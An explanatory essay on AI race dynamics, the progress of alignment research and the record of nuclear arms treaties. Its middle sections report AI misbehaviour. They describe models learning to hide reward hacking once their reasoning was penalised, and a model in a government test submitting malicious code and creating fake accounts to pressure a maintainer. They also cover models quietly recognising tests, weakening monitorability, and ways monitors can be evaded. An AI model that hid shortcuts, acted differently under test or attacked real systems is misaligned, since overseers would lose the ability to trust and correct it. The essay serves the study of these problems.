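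In one example, the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it, and enmity is 0.3. If the strongest version has a risk above about 20%, both states can settle on not using it. Below about 17%, they always use it. If researchers reduce the strongest version's risk from 21% to 16%, the states switch to it, and the risk of each attempt rises from 5% to 16%. Further research would bring the risk down again, since neither state has a stronger version to switch to.

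Greater enmity between states never makes an AI race safer, but it does make safety research more likely to help. States that hate each other will gamble on the strongest version of the AI anyway, so making that version safer reduces the danger. Less hostile states may be holding back because of the risk, and a small safety improvement can remove their reason to do so.

Research losing part of its benefit is more plausible than research backfiring completely, though how often the latter would happen is uncertain. The model by Stafford and colleagues allows only a few levels of performance, so a small change can make a state switch suddenly from caution to a gamble. Modeling Cooperation says total risk can rise in its own model too, but only under restrictive assumptions that are highly unlikely to hold in practice.

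Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes withhold a partial advance until it can cut the risk substantially, or work on the safety of less powerful versions so that states choose those instead. They mention fully autonomous weapons, which major powers had held back from for fear of terrible mistakes. A method that prevented half of those mistakes might persuade an army to use the weapons. But while a method is withheld, other researchers cannot check or improve it.

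They also find that a state that has fallen behind gives up if it has no realistic hope of winning, but gambles if it is desperate and still has a chance. In the second case, the race can become safer when the state catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives this some support. Human players raced in pairs and chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind made players more likely to choose the unsafe option. But the experiment varied a private risk, which falls on the player who takes it, and people playing a short game have much less at stake than a government or a company.

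### Why companies race towards something they fear

Some leaders of AI companies warn publicly about the dangers of advanced AI while pushing hard to develop it, and economic models from 2026 help explain why. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, each firm spends a larger share on speed as the number of firms grows. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. As UChicago Harris (2026) explains, a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival, so it may as well try to win.

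Telling such firms about the danger would not stop them, since they already know. Giving them more resources can make them safer if there are only a few firms, but makes the race more dangerous once there are too many. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore see possible benefits in having fewer firms, or in a cautious public project. A firm could also commit to safety in a way that its rivals believe, which should lead them to slow down too.

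Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two selfish firms would slow down without a government. In their model, safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, as a fraction of the fastest possible AI development. There is no danger while AI stays behind safety research, but a firm that overtakes it exposes both to disaster. Let *a* be the rate at which profits grow when both firms advance at full speed. Both are better off keeping to the pace of safety research, rather than racing, if the yearly risk of disaster from racing is at least:

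(1 − *g*) × *a*

If profits would grow by 10% a year and safety research moves at half the speed of AI, the threshold is 5% a year. If safety research moves at 90% of the speed of AI, the threshold falls to 1%, because the firms would give up little profit by waiting for it. This is an important argument for technical work, since here faster safety research reduces what firms lose by holding back instead of encouraging them to take risks.

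Safety research still doesn't guarantee restraint. Each firm may race because it expects the other to, even when both would prefer to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh find that this can happen even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI possibly can. They also find that the firms always race when the risk is low. So an invention that only makes a disaster less likely when AI is ahead of safety research may encourage the race, while one that helps safety research catch up makes cooperation easier.

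Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes cooperation harder, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, teams are safer when they know less, because they decide only once and can use information only to judge how much risk they need to take. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other over time, and a firm that expects its rival to notice and respond has less to gain by speeding up. Openness is therefore more useful if developers can act on what they learn.

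### More safety work or more time

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares extra safety research with a slower race. In its model, three laboratories start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and try to reach AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe on the way. Gan took both figures from a worked example by AI Futures Project, so they are inputs to the model, not findings.

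The laboratories use 5% of their computing power for safety research. Requiring all of them to use 25% would lower the chance of catastrophe to 54%, while requiring them all to slow down, so that the same progress took 69 months, would lower it to 4%.

The difference comes from how safety knowledge grows in the model. Half of it accumulates without any dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the compute spent on it. Spending five times as much therefore speeds up learning only about 1.6 times:

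0.5 + 0.5 × √5 ≈ 1.6

Slowing down gives researchers almost four times as much time. Each year of ordinary safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by nearly two thirds, so the extra years greatly reduce the danger.

The result depends on the assumption that researchers learn at the same rate whether or not AI is improving. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this, although it opposes racing. Alignment researchers need advanced systems to study, and very capable AI could do some of the research itself. If most progress in alignment depends on progress in AI, slowing AI would slow alignment too, and raising *t* or delaying the race would do less for *p*. The objection is weaker against a pause that begins once capable systems exist, because researchers could keep studying and using them. The benefit of any delay also depends on how much of the extra time people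 would spend on safety.

One laboratory can't get most of this benefit by itself. Gan finds that if one adopts the slower pace, its rivals only partly slow down. He applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. It provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed. The audits could reduce risk by improving safety work, but in the model they would not slow the race, because each company would still gain just as much by going faster.

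### When research is enough on its own

Technical work can be enough if the safe way to build AI is also about the cheapest, and if researchers find it before anyone builds a system that could cause a catastrophe. Then *q* is close to 1 and the outcome depends almost entirely on *p*. Technical work can also be enough with a more expensive method if one careful developer has a long lead and can use its AI to protect everyone else. If many developers are close together in the race, some may not use even a cheap method. If 20 developers decide independently and each is 99% likely to use it, the chance that all of them do is 82%.

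Coordination is necessary when a safety method is expensive, when one careless developer can cause a catastrophe, or when the method takes more time than the race allows. Helping the more careful competitor is not a reliable substitute for coordination. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidizing safety-conscious developers does not reliably promote safety when they are only a little more careful than their rivals.

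A law could take the place of a treaty if all the dangerous developers are in one country. Either could limit how powerful systems may be, or how quickly companies develop them, without stopping development. Such a limit would prevent companies from using every safety improvement to develop faster, so the full benefit of safety research would go to reducing risk. Cheaper safety methods would also make the limit easier to keep, because a company would have less to gain by breaking it.

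## How much technical safety research has achieved

The case for research depends heavily on *p*, the chance that a working safety method exists in time. Nobody can measure *p* directly, but scholars have studied which social problems engineers tend to solve, and alignment research now has enough results to judge how closely alignment resembles those problems.

### Three rules for a technological fix

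Some forty years after Weinberg wrote about technological fixes, Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson asked in the journal *Nature* why some of them work and others disappoint. According to Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, they wanted to help the people who guide technology policy decide where to invest and what to expect. They proposed three rules:

- The fix acts on the cause of the problem.
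- People can measure its effects without ambiguity.
- Researchers can build on an established technical core.

According to the blog post *Three rules for technological fixes*, Sarewitz and Nelson argued that research on vaccinating children had been much more productive than research on teaching them to read, though both subjects have been studied extensively. A vaccine acts inside the body, so it works about equally well whoever gives the injection. Doctors can measure a measles vaccine's effect by counting cases, and a laboratory developing a new vaccine can start from older ones that work. A reading method depends on the teacher, the child and the home, so it may succeed in one school and fail in the next.

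Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz, of the University of Zaragoza, suggest using the rules to screen technologies as one part of making policy, which is a sensible way to apply them to AI safety. If alignment fails a rule, it may still be solved, but another year of research will probably achieve less than a year of vaccine research would.

### Whether safety methods act on the cause

Research might address the causes of misbehaviour in AI systems, though it cannot remove the rivalry between companies. The misbehaviour comes largely from training, which researchers can change. But a change in training may remove the signs of a problem without fixing it.

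Google came across an example by accident. AI models often write out their reasoning before they answer. During reinforcement learning, the part of training that uses rewards, some learn reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts like the instant checkmate in the chess example. In one small training run, which was not part of any product, a penalty for these shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning.

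According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words to do with hacking became 61% rarer during training, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. Over the same period, the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the 26% rise. The number it did not mention then rose from 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the model by the words in its reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably led it to leave shortcuts unmentioned. *Developing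 Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this case as a reason why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) finds that safety training can reduce or increase the harmful behaviour a model develops during later reinforcement learning, depending on the design of the training environment. A developer therefore can't assume that a method that worked in one environment will work in another.

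Other results are more encouraging. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, reports that training aimed specifically at safety reduced their vulnerability substantially more than growth in general ability would predict, and takes this as grounds for cautious optimism. Some misbehaviour has also become rarer in newer models. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off, when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), newer Claude models attacked less often.

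But the newer models also more often produced statements that they were being tested. They may therefore have behaved better partly because they recognised the test, and the attack rate alone is not enough to determine how much of the improvement this explains.

### What safety benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models by their scores. Companies often report safety benchmarks when they release a model, and a higher score looks like progress in safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether such scores show anything beyond the new model being more capable.

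They first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 ordinary benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They calculated the score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the results that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. The score accounted for about 71% of the variation. Then they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, 0 means they have no consistent relationship, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

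| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats different groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
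| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |

A company could improve the first three scores by training a bigger model, and then advertise the result as a safety advance. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. Some of the improvement may be real, since a model with more medical knowledge gives less dangerous medical advice. But that improvement would have happened without any safety researchers, so it is weak evidence of what another researcher could add.

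The last two rows are more worrying because the more capable models in this set were worse at avoiding flattery and at avoiding harm in the games. A developer that improves those scores while making its models more capable has achieved something that greater capability alone would not have produced. The models compared are now very old, though, and newer ones may show a different pattern.

The correlations also depend on what researchers compare. The Brier score is a common measure of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right. Across different language models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.955 between the Brier score and plain accuracy, so ranking models by it mostly shows which ones know more. But they accept that it may isolate calibration when researchers try several techniques on the same model. A benchmark that is poor for comparing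 companies can therefore still be good for testing a method.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) shows how a method can be tested carefully. AI systems act as the researchers, proposing methods and trying to raise scores on three to five benchmarks for each kind of failure. The benchmarks differ enough to make narrow tricks less useful. For example, the benchmarks for jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's refusals) disguise harmful requests by adding text designed to confuse the model, asking it to play a role, or rewording the request. Another benchmark, which the AI researchers never see, tests whether the improvement carries over to new cases. Three more check that the model hasn't become worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

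This design largely meets the rule about measurement, but only for failures that people already understand well enough to test. The word "well-characterized" in the title matters because nobody can write a benchmark for a failure they have not thought of.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four benchmarks for AI agents, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, shows a model records of what an agent did and asks whether it was unsafe. The usual score, called F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction *π* of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them, and a fraction *π* of its warnings are correct. Its score is:

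2*π* ÷ (1 + *π*)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that labels every record "unsafe" gets an F1 score of 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. A developer choosing by this score could therefore prefer a program that always gives the same answer to a model that can partly distinguish the records.

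The benchmarks also gave conflicting results about which models were safest. Llama-3.1-8B ranked safest of 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. But on R-Judge, it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless, the worst result of the 18. AgentHarm gives a model credit for any part of a harmful task it leaves undone, whether it refused or was unable to do it, so a weak model can look safe.

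Wang and colleagues argue that no single score can stand for safety. They do not take the disagreement among the benchmarks as proof that any of them is bad, since each measures something different. They also warn about small samples. With seven models, doing well on AgentHarm seemed to go with doing badly at recognising harmless records (a correlation of −0.64), but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02.

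*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) is more encouraging. It finds that behaviours such as honesty and resistance to manipulation tend to go together in models. It also cites the MASK benchmark, on which honesty did not rise with general capability. If these results hold up, it may be possible to measure something like a general level of alignment, separate from capability. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' findings, because judging an agent's records and resisting a harmful request may depend on different abilities.

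Even a good benchmark is less useful when a model can recognise it as a test. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) adds that measured safety depends on evaluation conditions, and that most critics have overlooked the effect of the answer format, such as multiple choice or free text. Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Flying blind into the AI age*, say better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI are urgently needed. Researchers can often tell whether a method reduced a particular failure in a particular test, but they have no agreed way to tell how much safer one generation of AI is than the last.

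### Whether there is a technical core to build on

Some AI safety methods work well enough that companies use them every day. Training on human ratings helped turn models that continued a text into assistants that mostly do what people ask. Companies also use separate AI models, called classifiers, to screen conversations for dangerous requests. Both methods are now standard, and engineers improve them step by step.

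One of Anthropic's projects shows how well technical safety research can go when the goal is clear. In February 2026 the company set a goal of finding weaknesses in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for new jailbreaks. Hundreds of people had taken part. Its deadline was January 2027, and it said it was only moderately confident of succeeding. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached the goal in October 2026 with an automated system, which it compared with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers since April. Anthropic judged its own success, but it had published the test in advance.

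The project was about stopping people from misusing AI, not about the AI's own aims. Cheng points out that Anthropic's roadmap of its highest-priority safety goals contains no goal for alignment. The company does a lot of alignment research, so the omission is not a sign of indifference. Alignment may be missing because it is much harder to specify what result would count as success.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, seemed to offer a firmer basis for safety. If people could fully explain how a model works, they could look for bad aims directly instead of relying on how it behaves in tests. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and many other institutions, set out what remained unsolved.

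A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to reach, and the two best-known interpretability teams have turned to more practical goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's team, describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where researchers can measure progress with experiments. Anthropic's team had long aimed to break a model into understandable parts and explain how they work together. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

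This was partly a retreat, but the team also had better uses for its time. Anthropic's models had misbehaved in ways that needed explaining, such as attacking real computer systems and trying to hide forbidden actions. The team also had new tools that worked. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to translate a model's internal activity into ordinary English. The method trains two copies of the model, one to describe in words a list of numbers from inside the model, and the other to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. If the second copy succeeds, the description must have contained much of the information in the numbers.

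Anthropic used this tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The tool's descriptions revealed cases where the model had recognised a test without saying so, and the researchers confirmed their findings with other methods. They also had AI agents try to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the tool did better than agents without it, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

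Nothing in the method's training explicitly requires the descriptions to be true, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code that reads like sensible English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, which is reassuring but does not guarantee that they are true. Lindsey's team now bases some of Anthropic's monitors on tools of this kind, but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

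That main line still consists largely of reading what models write and do, and it is getting weaker. AISI tests leading models before their release and tracks how easily monitors could catch them doing something undesirable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some of them faster than the institute had expected. Similarly, Lindsey says his team changed direction because more of a model's thinking now happens without appearing in its written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes oversight as ever more critical because alignment is unsolved.

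The largest difference from vaccines is how quickly the target changes. Measles changes so little that a vaccine developed decades ago still works, whereas AI developers replace their models every few months. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of dangerous actions by current models and 20% by the next generation. If researchers then halve the misses, the rate returns to 10%, so the danger is no lower than before even though their work was excellent. Judging research only by whether AI has become safer would therefore underestimate what it achieves. But if the field needs this much progress just to keep the danger from growing, it may not reach a solution in time.

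### What would change an optimist's or a pessimist's mind

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, published in January 2025, the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak was cautiously optimistic. He did not think AI would become safe without deliberate effort. Commercial aviation now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but it took 50 years to cut deaths per kilometre travelled by a factor of about a hundred. He expected AI to advance much faster than that, and to go wrong in far more ways than an aeroplane can.

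Barak's optimism came from treating safety as an engineering problem with many partial solutions. He wanted AI to comply reliably with detailed written rules, as people in a well-run institution do, instead of working out for itself what is best for humanity. Developers would spend a fixed and sufficiently high share of their computing power on safety, and add more where the stakes are higher. Reliability would have to be very high, because an AI system that takes a million important actions a day and breaks the rules once in 100,000 actions still breaks them ten times a day. Barak acknowledged that nobody knew how to achieve that reliability.

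He also argued that detecting misuse matters more than preventing it. Someone who wants a model's help with a weapon needs to get past its refusals only once, but has to avoid detection every time. If a monitor notices just 5% of dangerous requests, a person who makes 100 of them has a 99.4% chance of triggering it at least once:

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

The calculation assumes that each request has an independent chance of detection. But a person or model that has found a blind spot may get past the monitor all 100 times, and a single action may be enough to cause a disaster.

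Later events have supported Barak's suspicion that the workings of AI models were too messy for a full explanation to be reliable, as the two interpretability teams have since moved away from seeking one. Events have weakened his view that interpretability was not necessary for alignment and that reading a model's written reasoning might be considerably more robust. Written reasoning now shows less of what models do, so looking inside them has become more important.

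Barak's most controversial claim was that humanity could survive an unaligned superintelligence. He pointed out that Kim Jong Un is probably one of the most misaligned people who ever lived, and he has nuclear weapons. The comparison works only if an unaligned AI would face others at least as strong, as North Korea does. Yudkowsky planned for the opposite case, in which the first AI past some threshold can overpower everyone else.

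Pessimists such as MIRI, which judged its own research to have largely failed, can accept most of the successes and still expect a catastrophe. They think methods that work on a system people can correct may fail on one they cannot. Barak assumed that future AI would be, to a significant extent, a scaled-up version of today's, so what researchers learn now would still apply. Much of the disagreement depends on this assumption, which experiments can partly test.

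An optimist should worry more if methods that worked on one generation of models repeatedly fail on the next, or if serious failures stop becoming rarer even though companies spend much more on preventing them. The decline in monitoring is already evidence of this kind. The evidence would be stronger if monitors that look inside models also began to fail.

A pessimist should become more hopeful if researchers could predict how a new model would misbehave before training it, because that would show that they understood the causes. Another good sign would be a fall in misbehaviour that lasts for several generations of models, including when neither a model's words nor its internal activity shows that it has recognised a test. A further test would be whether auditors can find flaws that another team has hidden in the most capable models. The experiments with deliberately misaligned models are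 an early version of this, though a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that develops by itself.

The most determined pessimists would reply that none of these tests involves an AI able to overpower the people testing it. No experiment on a weaker system can fully answer that objection. Someone who finds it convincing will see good results as a reason to continue the research, but not as justification for building an AI that powerful.

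## How much nuclear treaties have achieved

Governments have been signing nuclear treaties for more than sixty years, so the treaties have a much longer record than alignment research. Part of that record is visible in the numbers of warheads, nuclear-armed states and nuclear tests.

### The record in numbers

The world's nuclear arsenals peaked in 1986 at about 70,000 warheads. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026) estimated that there were 12,187 in January 2026, a fall of 83%. Russia has 5,420 of these and the United States 5,042. China has 620, France 370, the United Kingdom 225, India 190, Pakistan 170, Israel 90 and North Korea about 60.

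The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. Armed forces have 9,745 warheads available for use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier (Kristensen and Korda, 2026, *World nuclear forces*). SIPRI expects countries to start adding new warheads faster than they dismantle old ones.

The number of nuclear-armed states has grown more slowly than people feared. In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and "15 or 20" by 1975. In 1975 there were at most seven, and now there are nine. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, while Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory. But Kennedy's figures are a poor estimate of how many nuclear powers there would have been without any treaties, because he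 wanted a test ban and meant them as a warning of what might happen without one.

Nuclear testing has almost stopped:

| Period | Nuclear tests worldwide (rounded) |
|---|---|
| 1945–1949 | 7 |
| 1950s | 290 |
| 1960s | 700 |
| 1970s | 550 |
| 1980s | 440 |
| 1990s | 60 |
| 2000s | 2 |
| 2010s | 4 |
| 2020s | None confirmed |

North Korea carried out all six nuclear tests since 2000. The United States also accuses China of a secret test in 2020, as Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*.

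### What became of the main treaties

| Treaty | What it limits or limited | How the parties check or checked | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Each country's own instruments | In force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | The spread of nuclear weapons beyond the five countries that had tested them by 1967 | IAEA inspections | In force, but North Korea left in 2003 |
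| SALT I agreement, 1972 | The number of long-range missile launchers | Satellites | Expired in 1977 |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Missile defences | Satellites | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspections | The United States accused Russia of cheating and withdrew in 2019 |
| START I, 1991 | Long-range weapons, to 6,000 warheads a side under its counting rules | Inspections and exchanges of data | Expired in 2009 |
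| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | All nuclear test explosions | A worldwide network of sensors | Never entered into force |
| New START, 2010 | Long-range weapons, to 1,550 deployed warheads a side | Inspections and exchanges of data | Expired in February 2026 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Any development, possession or use of nuclear weapons | IAEA inspections | In force, without any nuclear-armed state |

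New START was in trouble long before it expired. Inspectors stopped their visits in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would keep to the treaty's limits. President Putin later offered to keep respecting the limits while the two countries negotiated a new agreement. President Trump turned the offer down, according to Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and his Secretary of State called for a new era of arms control that included China. Two days after the treaty expired, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

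China has little reason to join. Its arsenal is about an eighth the size of the American one, and in April 2026 its chief disarmament official said it had "no interest" in the talks the United States was proposing. In November the leaders of all three countries met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for nuclear agreements, called this useful but "woefully insufficient". It pointed out that the three already take part in such a dialogue, which began in 2010 and has produced no tangible results on arms control. The three countries are not negotiating any new limits. allAfrica's *Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer* (2026) reports that, according to the president of the UN General Assembly, the two largest arsenals had no binding limits for the first time since 1972.

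The NPT is in better shape legally than politically. The Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50* describes the bargain behind it, in which countries without nuclear weapons promised never to seek them, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament and share peaceful nuclear technology. Argentine critics called this "the disarmament of the disarmed". Members meet about every five years to review progress, and in May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row.

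The main dispute was over a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Israel and the United States had attacked Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran wanted the conference to condemn the attacks. Flatoff and Kimball report that the American delegation insisted on this sentence and that Iran rejected it. They also report that the five nuclear powers, which agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce their own arsenals. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) likewise blames the war and the five powers.

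The treaty still binds its members after a failed conference, so the loss of inspections in Iran matters more. SIPRI notes that the June 2025 attacks, which the attackers presented as a way to stop proliferation, led to the end of the IAEA's continuous monitoring there.

Countries frustrated with the nuclear powers drew up the 2017 prohibition treaty. It has 75 parties, and another 26 countries have signed it without ratifying. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) notes that none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, nor have the allies that rely on American nuclear protection. At the first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026, the parties agreed on a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing but postponed a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain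 outside* (2026). The treaty has not removed any warheads. Its supporters hope it will make the weapons less acceptable over time, which would be hard to detect after five years.

### How much of this the treaties caused

The fall in warheads is weaker evidence for treaties than it looks. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 in 1967, five years before the first treaty to limit American missiles. The world total rose from about 40,000 in 1972 to 70,000 in 1986, while the superpowers negotiated and signed agreements. SALT I limited launchers, so both sides put more warheads on each missile.

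Most of the reduction came after relations improved in the late 1980s, and some of the largest cuts were made without a treaty. In autumn 1991 President Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev made a similar pledge eight days later. Neither side inspected the other's withdrawals. Even START I and New START counted weapons that were ready to launch and did not require anyone to destroy a warhead.

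The treaties mainly made the reductions more predictable and harder to reverse. Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors watched. Under New START, the United States and Russia carried out more than 300 inspections and sent each other thousands of notices about the movement and status of their weapons. A general who knows roughly what weapons the other side has is less likely to plan for the worst. SIPRI reports that countries have become more secretive about their arsenals, partly because such agreements have broken down.

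The next few years will test how much New START was restraining American and Russian deployments. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) predicts that both countries will deploy more warheads, in Russia's case mainly by putting more on each missile. A quick increase would suggest that the limit had mattered. But Americans who want more warheads point to China's growing arsenal, so the United States might have wanted to leave the treaty anyway.

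It is similarly unclear how much treaties have limited nuclear testing. The 1963 treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but countries continued testing underground. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992, before the comprehensive ban existed. That ban still isn't in force because the United States, China and several other countries whose ratification is required haven't ratified it. Yet every country except North Korea appears to have kept to it since 1998. This may be partly because the treaty sets an expectation, because the countries that stopped had little left to learn from testing, or both.

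Researchers have used statistics to study the NPT more than any other nuclear treaty. Their main difficulty is that countries which don't want the bomb are more likely to sign. Suppose 80 countries have little interest in nuclear weapons and each has a 1% chance of building them, while 20 others are keen and each has a 30% chance. If 76 of the first group and 4 of the second sign a treaty that has no effect, it will still look very effective, because about 2.5% of the signatories will build weapons, compared with 24% of the countries that stayed out.

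Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, tried to correct for this. They used each country's record on other agreements to estimate how willing it was to commit to treaties like the NPT, and accounted for that when comparing members with non-members. Joining the NPT was still associated with a lower chance of pursuing nuclear weapons. This is better evidence than a simple comparison, but a government's general attitude to treaties does not fully reveal whether it secretly wants a bomb.

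Other studies reach different conclusions. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, discusses 13 studies with varied results and considers whether statistics can measure the treaty's effect at all. Almost every country has joined, which leaves few for comparison. The treaty also affects non-members, because members restrict what they sell to them.

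CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that only North Korea has withdrawn from the treaty, and that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. One explanation is that inspections make cheating riskier and reduce uncertainty about what other countries are doing. A government that trusts its neighbour's declarations has less reason to start its own weapons programme.

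The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, though nobody can say how many more nuclear-armed states there would be without it. But Iraq and Libya both pursued weapons while they were members, and war and outside pressure did much to end their programmes. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on American protection, to stop work that could have led to a bomb. The treaty made that pressure easier to justify, but would have been much weaker without a powerful country behind it.

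The evidence on treaties in general is discouraging. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman et al., 2022) reviewed 224 studies of treaties on subjects from human rights and the environment to security and trade, and combined the results of the 82 higher-quality ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently did what they were meant to. In the other fields, enforcement was the only feature negotiators could control that seemed able to make treaties more effective. The treaties that worked seemed to do so by changing what governments regarded as normal, rather than through slow legal processes.

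The review is a good reason not to assume that a signed agreement will change behaviour, but it is a less reliable guide to treaties such as New START. Studies of this kind need many countries to compare, and a treaty between two rivals leaves no comparable group outside it. Such a treaty also resembles a trade agreement in that each side benefits only while it keeps its own promise. If Russia had built more missiles, the United States could have done the same. A government that mistreats its own citizens faces no such response from the other parties to a human rights treaty.

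### Chemical weapons have inspectors and biological weapons do not

The treaties on chemical and biological weapons are a useful comparison because each bans a whole class of weapons and nearly every country has joined them. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has 193 parties, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has 190. The chemical treaty created an inspection agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), while the biological treaty has no inspectors.

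By 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of every stockpile that countries had declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which SIPRI calls one of the most successful disarmament treaties. The Soviet Union, by contrast, signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its secret weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but nobody had the right to inspect the site, and Russia did not admit the leak until 1992.

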